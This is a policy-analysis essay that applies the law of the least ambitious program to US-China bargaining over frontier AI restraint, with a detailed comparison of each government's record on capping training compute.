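# Is the United States or China the More Reluctant Party on Frontier AI Restraint?

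## Why does it matter which state is the least ambitious?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies in the United States and China build the leading models, and both governments face calls to limit how those companies train and release them. A restraint is a limit that a state accepts on what it, its armed forces or its companies may do with AI. This excludes limits that a state imposes only on its rival, such as American controls on the sale of advanced chips to China, which hold back Chinese developers but do not limit what American developers may build.

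Each government has a reason to avoid restraint because the other may carry on without it. One way to address this is for each to promise to limit frontier AI if the other does, and only as far as the other does. The level of restraint then depends on the more reluctant party, the state willing to do less, because the other has promised to go no further. The more eager state's plans therefore have little effect on the outcome.

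The bargain is still hypothetical. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, called for a global slowdown in AI development. The Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026) reported that President Trump played down the idea, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins", and that China's foreign ministry complained of "fearmongering". NDTV Profit's *'Traitors, Beware'* reported that Trump also argued China would benefit most if the United States slowed down. That is a good argument against slowing down alone, but it does not apply to a slowdown that binds China equally. People often confuse the two. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imagined dialogue, the advocate proposes that the two countries agree on a red line for starting a pause and green lines for ending it, but the opponent keeps objecting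 as if America would stop alone. Trump's claim that "whoever wins AI, wins" is harder to answer this way, because a state that expects to win a race has some reason to refuse even an equal limit.

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a meeting due by November. Beijing says it wants a relationship of "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Its commerce ministry has offered talks on "equality and mutual benefit" while threatening countermeasures if Washington acts against Chinese AI companies, according to The Business Times' *China 'willing' to hold AI talks with US despite row over models* (2026). These phrases would fit an arrangement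 in which each side matches the other's restraint, but they are also standard diplomatic language and commit neither side to any particular level of restraint.

### Underdal's law

Klaus Naumann, a German general who once chaired NATO's military committee, said that "the slowest ship sets the pace of the entire convoy". In political science, the idea that the least willing member sets a group's pace is called the law of the least ambitious program, a name the Norwegian scholar Arild Underdal gave it in a 1980 book on fisheries in the North-East Atlantic. The political scientists Hovi and Sprinz examined the law in a 2006 paper, *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, and quote his original wording. When states can manage a problem only if all the significant parties agree, and they judge the proposed regulation separately from other issues, "collective action will be limited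 to those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party". In 1998 Underdal added that only pivotal parties, those the agreement cannot do without, hold a veto in practice.

The law rests on three assumptions:

- A decision needs the consent of every state that it is meant to cover.
- States are rational, in the sense that they judge a proposal by the consequences they expect from it.
- Each state cares only about its own payoff, and neither gains nor loses satisfaction from what others receive.

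Each state has a limit on how much restraint it will accept, beyond which it would rather have no agreement at all. The least ambitious state has the lowest limit. It will not sign a proposal that exceeds that limit, the agreement needs its signature, and the states that want more restraint have no way to make it sign.

The assumption about consent fits the American and Chinese case well, because no one can outvote either government and force it to limit its own laboratories. Rationality is the usual simplification, and Underdal did not claim that any of his assumptions were literally true. The assumption about payoffs fits worst. Lizzi Lee, a fellow at the Asia Society Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that each country wants to prevent the other from establishing "a tech chokepoint over them", the Los Angeles Times reported. States with that aim care about their position relative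 to each other, so they may turn down an agreement that would make both safer if they think it would help the rival more.

This is consistent with the law, because the least willing state still sets the limit. But it probably makes the limit lower than it would be between states that looked only at their own gains. It also means that a state's reluctance can change with its place in the race, even if it thinks AI is just as dangerous as before.

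The law applies only under two conditions. The first is that each regulation is judged by itself, which excludes bargains in which a state gives way on one issue in return for something on another. The second is that each state decides for itself if talks fail. Hovi and Sprinz point out that where common rules already exist, the need for consent can protect those rules against the state that likes them least.

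### Why these two states are indispensable

Underdal's later qualification matters because a large state is not necessarily pivotal. Hovi and Sprinz give the example of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, which came into force even though the United States had repudiated it. The other parties could still cut their own emissions, and those cuts did some good.

Frontier AI seems different, at least where the danger comes from the most capable system that anyone builds. If only one of the two leading states stops, the other will still build that system, perhaps somewhat later. Stopping alone therefore adds little safety, and the state that stops has less influence over the system, perhaps much less. This argument is weaker for restraints that do some good even when only one state adopts them. For example, a government that tests its own companies' models may catch a dangerous fault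 whether or not its rival does the same.

The gap between the two countries also matters, because an agreement could leave out a distant follower for some years without much harm. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, judges that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Amodei wrote in his September essay that "global pacing will require cooperation with China". His view carries more weight because he also argued there for keeping advanced chips out of Chinese hands, and so is hardly inclined to flatter Beijing. Both men are informed but have stakes in the matter, and their judgements are not measurements of what either country could build without the other. Still, it is hard to devise a plausible global limit on frontier AI that leaves out China, or one that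 leaves out the United States, since it is the leader.

A third party cannot supply the missing restraint itself, but it might change how much restraint the reluctant state will accept. In the 1980s the European Community negotiated a directive on pollution from large power plants. The decision had to be unanimous, and Britain was the least ambitious member. According to Hovi and Sprinz, other governments compensated Britain's former allies in the negotiation, which left Britain isolated, and it eventually made concessions. Allies or trading partners could try something similar on AI, offering payments for agreeing or applying pressure for refusing. Amodei's plan also gives allies a role. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* says that under the plan, democratic governments would coordinate their safety standards, and there would also be negotiations with China.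 A third country could also make an agreement harder to reach if its developers reached the frontier outside it, because that country would then become indispensable too, and the agreement could go no further than it would accept.

### How two matching promises settle

A matching condition is a state's promise to restrain itself as much as its rival does, but no more. The floor is the level of restraint that both states end up keeping under such promises.

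Suppose, purely for illustration, that the only restraint on the table is the number of weeks for which a company must hold back a finished model for testing. State X would accept up to 12 weeks if its rival did the same. State Y would accept up to 4. Write x and y for the weeks that each state actually requires. The two promises then support any pair of numbers that satisfies

x ≤ min(y, 12) and y ≤ min(x, 4).

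The left-hand condition implies that x is at most y, and the right-hand condition implies that y is at most x, so x and y must be equal. Neither can exceed 4, so the highest level that both promises support is four weeks each, the lower of the two offers.

If X raises its offer from 12 weeks to 20, both states stay at 4 weeks, because that is all Y has offered. If Y raises its offer from 4 weeks to 5, both states move to 5, so the extra week from the reluctant state adds two weeks of restraint in total, one on each side. It matters in practice which state is more reluctant because someone who spends years persuading the other government may succeed completely without adding any restraint.

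Each offer already assumes that the rival will reciprocate. How a state acts on its own may be a poor guide to what it would accept in a matched agreement, because the rival's restraint is part of what it would get in return.

### The problem of zero

The two promises support at most four weeks of testing, but three weeks each would also satisfy both, and so would zero. If neither state requires any testing, each is matching the other and has kept its promise. They could continue this way indefinitely while both sincerely said they were willing to do more.

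The same difficulty appears in the climate literature. Molina, Akçay and colleagues (2020), in *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements*, model two countries, each of which makes an unconditional cut in emissions and then a further cut in proportion to the other's unconditional one:

total cut = own unconditional cut + (matching factor × rival's unconditional cut)

At least one country must offer an unconditional cut, because if both offer zero, neither cuts anything, however high the matching factors are. Suppose each country matches the other's unconditional cut one for one, and one offers two units while the other offers one. Each then cuts three units in total.

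The model gives some reason to think that countries would put in a starting amount. Each country first commits to a matching factor, then chooses its unconditional cut in its own interest. Molina and colleagues prove that this leads to a single pattern of emissions, in which both countries emit less and are better off than they would be without an agreement. Matching gives each country more reason to cut emissions, because its own cuts now bring further cuts from the other. The proof assumes that the countries keep their matching promises and are indifferent to each other's payoff, and neither assumption is safe for the United States and China.

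Moving first also carries a risk. *A bargaining experiment on heterogeneity and side deals in climate negotiations* had laboratory subjects bargain over a global target as high and low emitters. Early unconditional cuts by the high emitters were important for reaching the target efficiently. But players also tended to take advantage of these cuts, asking to keep more of their own emissions as the other type conceded more. A government therefore has some basis for fearing that it will look naive if it moves first, and that fear gives it a reason to wait.

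Alternatively, both states could name a level in advance and have it take effect at the same time. *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* (Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues, 2023) describes a general version. Each country submits a rule stating the least it will do for any given effort by the others, and that minimum must never fall as the others do more. A calculation then finds the largest combination of efforts that all the rules support, and that combination becomes binding on everyone. In the testing example, it would select four weeks immediately, rather than zero.

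Heitzig and colleagues imagine countries doing this through ordinary legislation. In their example, country A passes a law offering to cut one gigatonne of carbon for every two cut worldwide, up to ten. Three other countries then pass laws offering to cut eight each if the world total reaches thirty. The offers add up to thirty-four (ten plus three times eight), so every condition is met and all four laws take effect at once. No country has to make cuts before the others have committed. However, the simulations assume full compliance, and Heitzig and colleagues acknowledge that weakly binding laws would need monitoring and perhaps sanctions, as any treaty would. Two rivals that accuse each other of bad faith would presumably need more monitoring than most countries.

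Some evidence also suggests that negotiating over one shared number helps. In *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation*, Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021) had groups of four people negotiate a binding contract on contributions to a common good from which they benefited unequally. According to *A Model United Nations Experiment on Climate Negotiations*, groups that negotiated a uniform minimum contribution did substantially better than groups whose members made separate commitments, and better than groups that negotiated a more complicated common scheme. Four paid volunteers are very different from two nuclear powers, but the reason for the result is fairly general. A person who proposes a higher common minimum is asking everyone else to contribute more too, and doesn't risk contributing alone.

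### More than one scale

Hovi and Sprinz point out that the law needs at least a ranking of proposals from less to more ambitious. Ranking is easy when proposals differ only in how many weeks of testing they require. In practice, Hovi and Sprinz note, the ranking may be unclear, because one proposal may cover more issues while another imposes stricter rules on fewer.

Restraint on AI is especially hard to compare between states because it can take many forms. A state might accept a cap on the computing power used to train a model, limit the release of open-weight models (which anyone can download and run outside the developer's control), limit its armed forces' use of AI, require safety tests before release, or accept a role for United Nations institutions. These measures have no common unit, and the two governments emphasise different ones. China's foreign ministry wants the UN to be the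 main channel for governing AI, Xinhua reports. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that he expected the new dialogue to include an exchange of practices for testing models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

Suppose each kind of restraint is scored from 0 to 4, and state X would go to 4 on testing but only to 1 on the UN, while state Y would go to 1 on testing and 4 on the UN. Both states total 5, and a different weighting could make either one the more reluctant. If their promises match on each kind of restraint, the floor is 1 on both, even though each state would have gone to 4 on one of them. Whether they could do better by trading concessions depends on how much each minds giving way where it is reluctant.

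## What counts as evidence that a state is reluctant?

To score two states on a scale from 0 to 4, we first have to decide what makes one proposal more ambitious than another. Hovi and Sprinz distinguish proposals' ambition in two senses, how far they depart from the status quo and how much cooperation they involve. Cooperation increases when more states take part, when the rules cover more issues or become stricter, and when an international body gains more authority over its members.

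The two meanings give the same ranking when every proposal adds rules, but they differ when a proposal removes some. Suppose one government wants to add a safety rule and another wants to scrap a rule of equal weight. Both proposals are equally far from the present position, so they are equally ambitious when measured by distance. A ranking by cooperation puts adding the rule first, leaving things alone second, and scrapping a rule last.

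This matters for AI because the United States scrapped some of its own rules in 2025. Measured by distance from the status quo, that was ambitious, so this measure doesn't help identify the more reluctant state. Hovi and Sprinz define ambition as the amount of cooperation, which suits frontier AI better. Their definition also lets us rank two proposals without first settling what the status quo is.

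### A five-step scale

Ambition in this sense can be measured in five steps. The United Nations needs its own version, because a state gives up some authority over its own decisions to an international institution.

| Score | Compute caps, open weights, military AI, testing | United Nations institutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Rejects restraint or offers nothing | Refuses to take part |
| 1 | Endorses the principle | Endorses a UN role in principle |
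| 2 | Runs voluntary measures | Takes part in UN bodies that can only advise |
| 3 | Binds its own companies or armed forces | Accepts duties towards a UN body, such as regular reporting |
| 4 | Accepts an international rule that others can check | Accepts UN decisions as binding |

On safety testing, for example, a government scores 1 if it says companies should test their models, 2 if it invites them to bring their models to a state laboratory, and 3 if it forbids the release of untested models. To score 4, it would have to accept an agreement that lets outsiders confirm the tests took place.

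The steps are in order but not equally spaced. For two rivals, the step from 3 to 4 is probably the largest, because it gives foreigners some view into laboratories or military programmes. The unequal spacing is another reason not to add up a state's scores across different kinds of restraint.

The scale also measures the legal form of a restraint, not its strictness, so a law that requires an afternoon of testing scores the same as one that requires three months. If both states score 3, we have to compare the content of their rules to judge which is more reluctant. A rule counts only towards the restraint it imposes. For example, a law that makes companies disclose how much computing power they use does not count as a limit on that use.

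Most of the evidence concerns what a state says or does alone. A state that already binds its own companies would presumably accept the same rule in a matched agreement. It might also accept more than it does alone, because it may be waiting for the other state to move. Low scores are therefore less certain than high ones, and a 0 for silence is less certain than a 0 for open refusal.

### What each kind of evidence costs

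Governments have reasons to misstate how much restraint they would accept. A government that wants a good reputation may exaggerate its willingness, and one that hopes for a concession in return for agreeing may exaggerate its reluctance. One way to judge the evidence is by what the government had to give up to produce it.

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make a signal costly. They can tie their hands, by creating a political penalty they will face later if they don't follow through, or sink costs, by incurring them at the outset, as a government does when it mobilises troops. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies these ideas to AI. It treats policy statements and votes in international bodies as ways of tying hands, and licensing requirements for AI as sunk costs. It also describes costs that a government commits to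 now but bears over time, such as continuing verification of AI systems or accounting for the chips in data centres.

These distinctions suggest a rough ranking, from the cheapest evidence to the most expensive:

1. A declaration costs a state some embarrassment if it acts otherwise, and a vague declaration may not cost even that.
2. A signature or vote on a non-binding text costs slightly more, because the state has accepted particular words that others can quote back to it.
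3. A domestic law costs companies money once they have to comply, and the government has to overcome their objections.
4. Actual conduct costs the most, because the state gives up the thing itself, such as a model that it keeps off the market or a weapon that it does not deploy.

A treaty that a state has ratified belongs with domestic law, or above it if others can check compliance.

Declarations and votes rank close together here, and both may be weak evidence when the stakes are high. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could reassure its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Their subject is narrower than limits on AI development, but the problem they describe applies to both. A government with aggressive aims could promise restraint, wait until it had an overwhelming lead, and then break its word. To prevent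 this, the penalty for breaking the promise would have to exceed the gain. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if breaking it seemed to benefit the country. Chinese leaders do not face competitive elections, so their penalty at home is probably even smaller.

Laws are better evidence, but only if the state enforces them. Where a state's conduct departs from its laws, the conduct should count for more. China's national standard on the safety of generative AI services took effect on November 1, 2025. In the introduction to its English translation of the standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), CSET questions how enforceable the stricter measures are, given how intensely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they replace their models.

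Conduct can also mislead. If a company holds back a model for its own reasons, that is evidence about the company, not the government. And a state doesn't show restraint by not building something it can't build.

### The main documents

Two American and three Chinese documents set out most of what the two governments said about frontier AI between 2023 and 2025.

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Executive orders instruct federal agencies, but this one also reached companies because it used the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. The order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring companies that were developing the most powerful models to report their training plans, how they protected the finished models from theft, and the results of their safety tests.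 Until the secretary set other criteria, this requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, but the order did not limit the size of a model.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, the day he took office. Later that month he signed Executive Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025), which told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to write a new plan. They published America's AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025. The lawyers Rubin, Damle and colleagues (2025) explain in *President Trump's AI Action Plan* that the plan recommends actions to federal agencies but does not formally bind them or private companies.

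Chinese President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at an international forum in Beijing in October 2023. China then sent it to the UN Secretary-General with a covering letter, the *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (United Nations, 2023). The Initiative is a set of proposals to all countries and has no legal force.

The AI Safety Governance Framework is more technical and is meant to put the Initiative into practice. TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, issued *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* on September 9, 2024. According to DataGuidance's overview, *China*, it is general guidance on risks, not a mandatory law or national standard. Version 2.0 followed on September 15, 2025. The official announcement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to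 Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, credits the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from a European project that follows Chinese standards, reports that the new version keeps the old structure and adds a system for grading risks.

China's third document, the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2025), is easy to confuse with the American plan, which came out three days earlier. The World AI Conference and High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance published the Chinese plan on July 26, 2025. It calls on "all parties" to act but is not binding.

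Of these five documents, only Executive Order 14110 provided for legal duties on companies, and it lasted less than fifteen months. China also regulates its companies through separate laws and standards. Comparing only the two governments' strategies would miss much of what China requires, so this difference does not show that China is the more reluctant state.

### Four traps

Cheap talk is a statement that a government can make or ignore without consequence. The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, introduces its proposals with the words "we would like to suggest". One of them asks all countries, "especially major countries", to take a "prudent and responsible attitude" to military AI. A government could deploy almost any weapon and still describe its attitude as prudent. Support for such a principle earns a 1, and a higher score would require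 a commitment specific enough for someone to show that China had broken it.

*Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) uses a model of crisis bargaining to argue that even costless statements by an adversary can change how other states see its intentions. One reason, in that setting, is that a state that appears hostile may drive others to arm or form alliances against it. A friendly declaration might therefore make talks on AI easier to start, but it does not show how much restraint the state would accept in them.

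A state should not get credit for restraint when it supports a rule that would mainly constrain its rival. The Initiative opposes disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". This rule would mostly constrain the United States, which leads in AI and restricts the sale of advanced chips to China. China would give up little, so its support is not evidence that it would restrain itself. An American refusal would not be good evidence of reluctance either, because the United States might reject this rule but accept one that constrained both countries more equally.

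The same thing can happen in the other direction. If the United States proposed freezing each country's computing power at its present level, neither could add more, but the United States would keep its lead. Few rules would restrict both states equally, so this is a matter of degree. It helps to ask what the state that supports a rule would itself have to stop doing.

Some controls look like safety restraint but have a different target. America's AI Action Plan, archived by AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), recommends that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate advanced Chinese models for "Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". A quick count of the plan's references to evaluation would include this as government testing of frontier models, even though it covers a rival's models, checks for propaganda instead of dangerous abilities,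 and requires no change from American developers.

Chinese rules raise a similar problem, partly because the word *ānquán* can mean either "safety" or "security", as CSET's translators point out. A rule on AI *ānquán* might deal with a model that helps someone make a weapon, a company that leaks its users' data, or answers that the Party dislikes. Singer and Sheehan's *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025) finds that China's leaders tend to reassert ideological control over technology when they feel technologically strong. An increase in Chinese regulation may therefore have little to do with fear of dangerous AI, and one has to read what each rule requires before counting it as evidence.

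Finally, a state's position on AI restraint can change. In 2024 the United States had an order in force, Executive Order 14110, that provided for compulsory reports from the largest developers. The order reproduced in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) revoked it as one of 78 earlier orders and memoranda. By July 2025 the official US plan described Executive Order 14110 as the beginning of "an onerous regulatory regime". An average of the two positions would describe neither government, so every score needs a date. For a bargain made now, the latest position matters most.

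Theories of signalling usually assume that a state's aims stay the same, so others can infer something about its future behaviour from a costly act today. But aims change when new people take office, and sometimes when the same people change their minds. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. Because of it, a signal that would be convincing from a state with fixed aims may convince no one.

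China's position has also changed, although the same party has remained in power. Singer and Sheehan divide its AI policy since 2017 into four periods. The government regulated very little until early 2020, then cracked down on technology companies until late 2022. After the release of ChatGPT, it loosened its rules so that Chinese companies could catch up. The fourth period began in early 2025 with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that performed close to the best American ones, and the direction of policy since then is harder to judge. In the past, Beijing tightened control when it grew more confident in its technology and loosened it when the economy was weak, and both conditions now hold.

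If Singer and Sheehan are right, China's score depends partly on where its leaders think they stand in the race. Both states' positions are therefore unstable. Under a matching condition, when one state repeals a restraint, its rival can drop the same restraint without breaking its promise. A government that expects the repeal may never adopt the restraint.

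## Which state is more reluctant to cap computing power?

Developers train frontier models by running arithmetic operations on specialised chips. More operations have generally produced more capable models, so limiting computing power could slow AI development without anyone having to define a dangerous model. Researchers count the operations in FLOP (floating-point operations), and the figure 10^26 recurs in both countries' rules. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, carries out roughly 4×10^14 operations a second during a large training run, so 100,000 of them would reach 10^26 in about a month.

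People often confuse four different policies on computing power:

- A cap on training runs forbids developers to train any model with more than a set number of operations.
- A reporting threshold makes developers tell the government when they pass a set number, but lets them carry on.
- A quota on chip exports limits how many chips foreign buyers can get, and leaves buyers at home alone.
- A ceiling on data centres limits how much computing power one site, or one country, may hold.

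Only the cap and the ceiling on data centres are limits that a state places on its own developers' computing power. Unlike the cap, the ceiling slows large training runs but doesn't rule them out. If it allowed only 10,000 chips at a site, those chips could still reach 10^26 operations in about ten months.

### The American record

Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies only to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a company could still train a model with ten times that much computing power. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, gives a lower threshold of 10^23 for biological models and states that the 10^26 threshold was never triggered before President Trump revoked the order. If that is right, the 10^26 threshold burdened companies very little.

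Biden's officials raised the possibility of going further. The text in the Federal Register directed the Secretary of Homeland Security to study models that might help someone make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and to recommend ways of "regulating or overseeing the training" of such models. But it did not cap computing power for them, and Biden also wanted more computing power in the United States. In January 2025 he signed an order on building AI infrastructure, published on GovInfo, which describes that infrastructure as a way to keep the country economically competitive.

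The same month, his Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion rule, which set export quotas. It barred sales of advanced chips to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, capped sales to about 120 other countries and exempted 18 allies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. It also restricted exports of model weights, the trained parameters of a model. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, points out that the department used the 10^26 figure again here. The rule did not limit the size of the models American companies could train at home.

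The quotas never took practical effect. BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, gave exporters 120 days to comply with most of the rule. In May 2025, under President Trump, the bureau announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce the requirements due to start on May 15, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

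The rule had mainly restrained other countries, so withdrawing it did not make the United States any less restrained. The pressure on China also continued. In September 2026 Amodei was still asking Washington to maintain its restrictions on selling China the most advanced chips, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

Trump's policy is to build as much as possible. Infrastructure is one of the three pillars of his Action Plan, which recommends faster permits for data centres and the energy projects that supply them. In his December 2025 executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), he linked American leadership in AI to "dominance across many domains".

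In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which sets up a voluntary scheme to give the government early access to some frontier models. The scheme covers models that the director of the National Security Agency finds, through testing, to have advanced cyber capabilities, so the amount of computing used in training no longer determines which models the government examines. He also ruled out reading the scheme as authority for any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing new models. A cap on computing power would need that kind of authority, because an official must be able to refuse a training run that is too large. Congress could still create it.

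Eight weeks later, employees of the companies the order was meant to help instead asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing the automation of AI research, in case a slowdown becomes necessary. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported that more than 1,100 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed the open letter, called "Pacing the Frontier". Within days the signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal 'real AI risk'*. They did not propose a cap. They did write that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", which is the problem a matching condition is meant to solve.

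The administration's bluntest replies came in September, after Amodei called for a slowdown in his essay and several rival chief executives supported him. Trump dismissed the companies' concerns as "a hoax". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing*. Vice President JD Vance was more guarded, saying that the administration was "concerned" and wanted to "regulate smartly", but that companies begging for regulation reminded him of a Trojan horse.

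David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told the companies that they were free to slow down on their own and should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", The Straits Times reported. He suspected them of wanting rules that would hold back newer rivals. That suspicion is reasonable, since large companies can often bear the cost of regulation more easily than small ones. But his advice doesn't address competition. A company that slows down alone falls behind the others, which is the reason the signatories gave for asking the government to act.

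Trump also told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he wanted "to keep it that way". Even if he came to believe the warnings, he would presumably still dislike a cap that narrowed the lead. Other American politicians disagree. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House of Representatives, called for "decisive action now so that we can slow down". A change of party in Washington might therefore change the American position.

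### The Chinese record

China's official policy also favours more computing power. In its *Global AI Governance Action Plan* of July 2025, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists computing power and data centres among the infrastructure that the world should build faster. The plan includes a few measures against waste, such as efficiency standards for AI's energy and water use, but these could make computing cheaper and so might lead companies to do more of it.

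The plan also calls on countries to "reduce and remove technology barriers", which presumably include American chip controls. Chinese officials have since been more direct. In September 2026 the minister of state security wrote that some countries were invoking national security to restrict others' access to advanced technology, according to *Китай обвинил ИИ-компании США в разжигании конфронтации*, a Russian-language report in The Insider that draws on the Washington Post. He complained that both the Biden and Trump administrations had held back Chinese AI by restricting exports of important chips. KPBS reported that China's commerce ministry accused the United States of pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry" in response to a separate American complaint that Chinese developers were copying capabilities from American models.

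President Xi Jinping set out China's general position at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. According to the summary in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026), he wanted "innovation-driven development" and AI that is "secure and controllable", and he promised developing countries training places and cooperation centres. The summary mentions no limit on China's own development.

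Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun complained of fearmongering in his reply to Amodei and did not mention a cap either. The ministry wanted AI development to be open and inclusive, according to NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*. The state-run newspaper Global Times more harshly called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions for containing China.

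Chinese officials recognise some of the dangers that lead people to propose caps. According to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*, the country's internet regulator had introduced an updated safety framework that stresses the need to watch whether AI is moving beyond human control. But Mint also reported that senior figures in China's AI industry have generally not called for a slowdown. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that Chinese AI experts rejected the idea in December and argued that innovation should continue alongside safety measures. They were not speaking for the government, but their opposition makes it less likely that Beijing is under pressure at home to offer a cap.

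### Has either government offered to cap itself?

Neither government offers to cap its own computing power in any of these laws, plans and statements. American rules on reporting and exports have used the 10^26 figure, and China's commerce ministry proposed it in October 2026 as a trigger for export licences, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). None of these rules would stop a company from training a larger model at home.

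Both states therefore score 0 on the five-step scale, and the United States would have scored 0 under Biden too. The evidence for the American score is stronger, at least for the present administration, because Trump was asked to slow AI development and rejected the idea itself.

China's reply is harder to interpret, because Amodei had combined two proposals. He wanted a global slowdown, but he also wanted measures against China alone. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that his essay called for a ban on selling China advanced chips or the machines that make them, and for action against smugglers and against Chinese use of data centres abroad. Any Chinese government would probably have rejected that combination. It is still unknown how Beijing would respond to an equal cap on both countries without the chip controls, so it makes sense to ask what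 each country would have to give up.

### How much would a cap cost each country?

The largest known training run, for Grok 4 from Elon Musk's xAI, used about 5×10^26 FLOP, according to a July 2026 summary by the research organisation Epoch AI. The largest Chinese runs used about 2×10^25 FLOP, according to estimates from Epoch that ChinaTalk cited in October, so the American run was about 25 times as large.

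Suppose the two governments agree to ban training runs of more than 10^26 operations. American companies have already done runs five times that size, so they would have to shrink their largest runs by 80%. Chinese companies could make theirs five times larger before reaching the limit.

Alternatively, both countries could cut their largest runs by 80%. The United States would come down to 10^26, as under the common ceiling. China would have to come down to 4×10^24, and the largest American run would still be 25 times as large as the largest Chinese one.

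| Rule | Largest US run (FLOP) | Largest Chinese run (FLOP) | US to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 5×10^26 | 2×10^25 | 25 to 1 |
| Common ceiling of 10^26 | 10^26 | 2×10^25, free to rise to 10^26 | 5 to 1, falling to 1 to 1 if China reaches the ceiling |
| Both cut by 80% | 10^26 | 4×10^24 | 25 to 1 |
| Both freeze at present levels | 5×10^26 | 2×10^25 | 25 to 1 |

The ceiling and the percentage cut would reduce American developers' computing power by the same amount, but they would affect the American lead very differently. A president who wants to stay ahead of China would prefer the percentage cut, or better still a freeze. A Chinese leader would prefer the ceiling, because the alternatives would write China's present disadvantage into an international agreement.

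Raising the ceiling doesn't remove this conflict. At 5×10^26, American companies could keep their training runs at the current size but not exceed it, while Chinese companies could make theirs 25 times larger. Epoch estimates that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If Chinese developers could keep up that pace, they would reach the higher ceiling in about two years. Lowering the ceiling would require cuts from Chinese companies only below 2×10^25, where American companies would have to make their runs at least 25 times smaller.

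These estimates are uncertain, and the American one may be out of date. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. If the largest American run had grown fivefold a year since then, it would have reached about 4×10^27 by October 2026, and a ceiling of 10^26 would require a cut of more than 97%. This is only an extrapolation, because companies do not always disclose how much computing they use. But if the American estimate is too low, a common ceiling would constrain the United States even more, and the ranking of the two countries would not change.

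Other measures also show a large American lead. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If the two countries limited every data centre to half the capacity of Colossus 2, its owner would have to shut down half of it, while Huawei could expand Horinger to about seven times its current capacity. A common cap on data centres would therefore divide the two governments much as a common cap on training runs would.

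Counting training operations may exaggerate the American lead in capability. ChinaTalk notes that Chinese developers often use a design in which only a small part of a large model is active at any time, and that training operations understate how powerful these models are. KPBS reported that by some measures Chinese models are as capable as American ones. That gives Washington another reason to dislike a shared cap on computing power, which would limit the resource American companies have most of while leaving both sides free to improve their designs.

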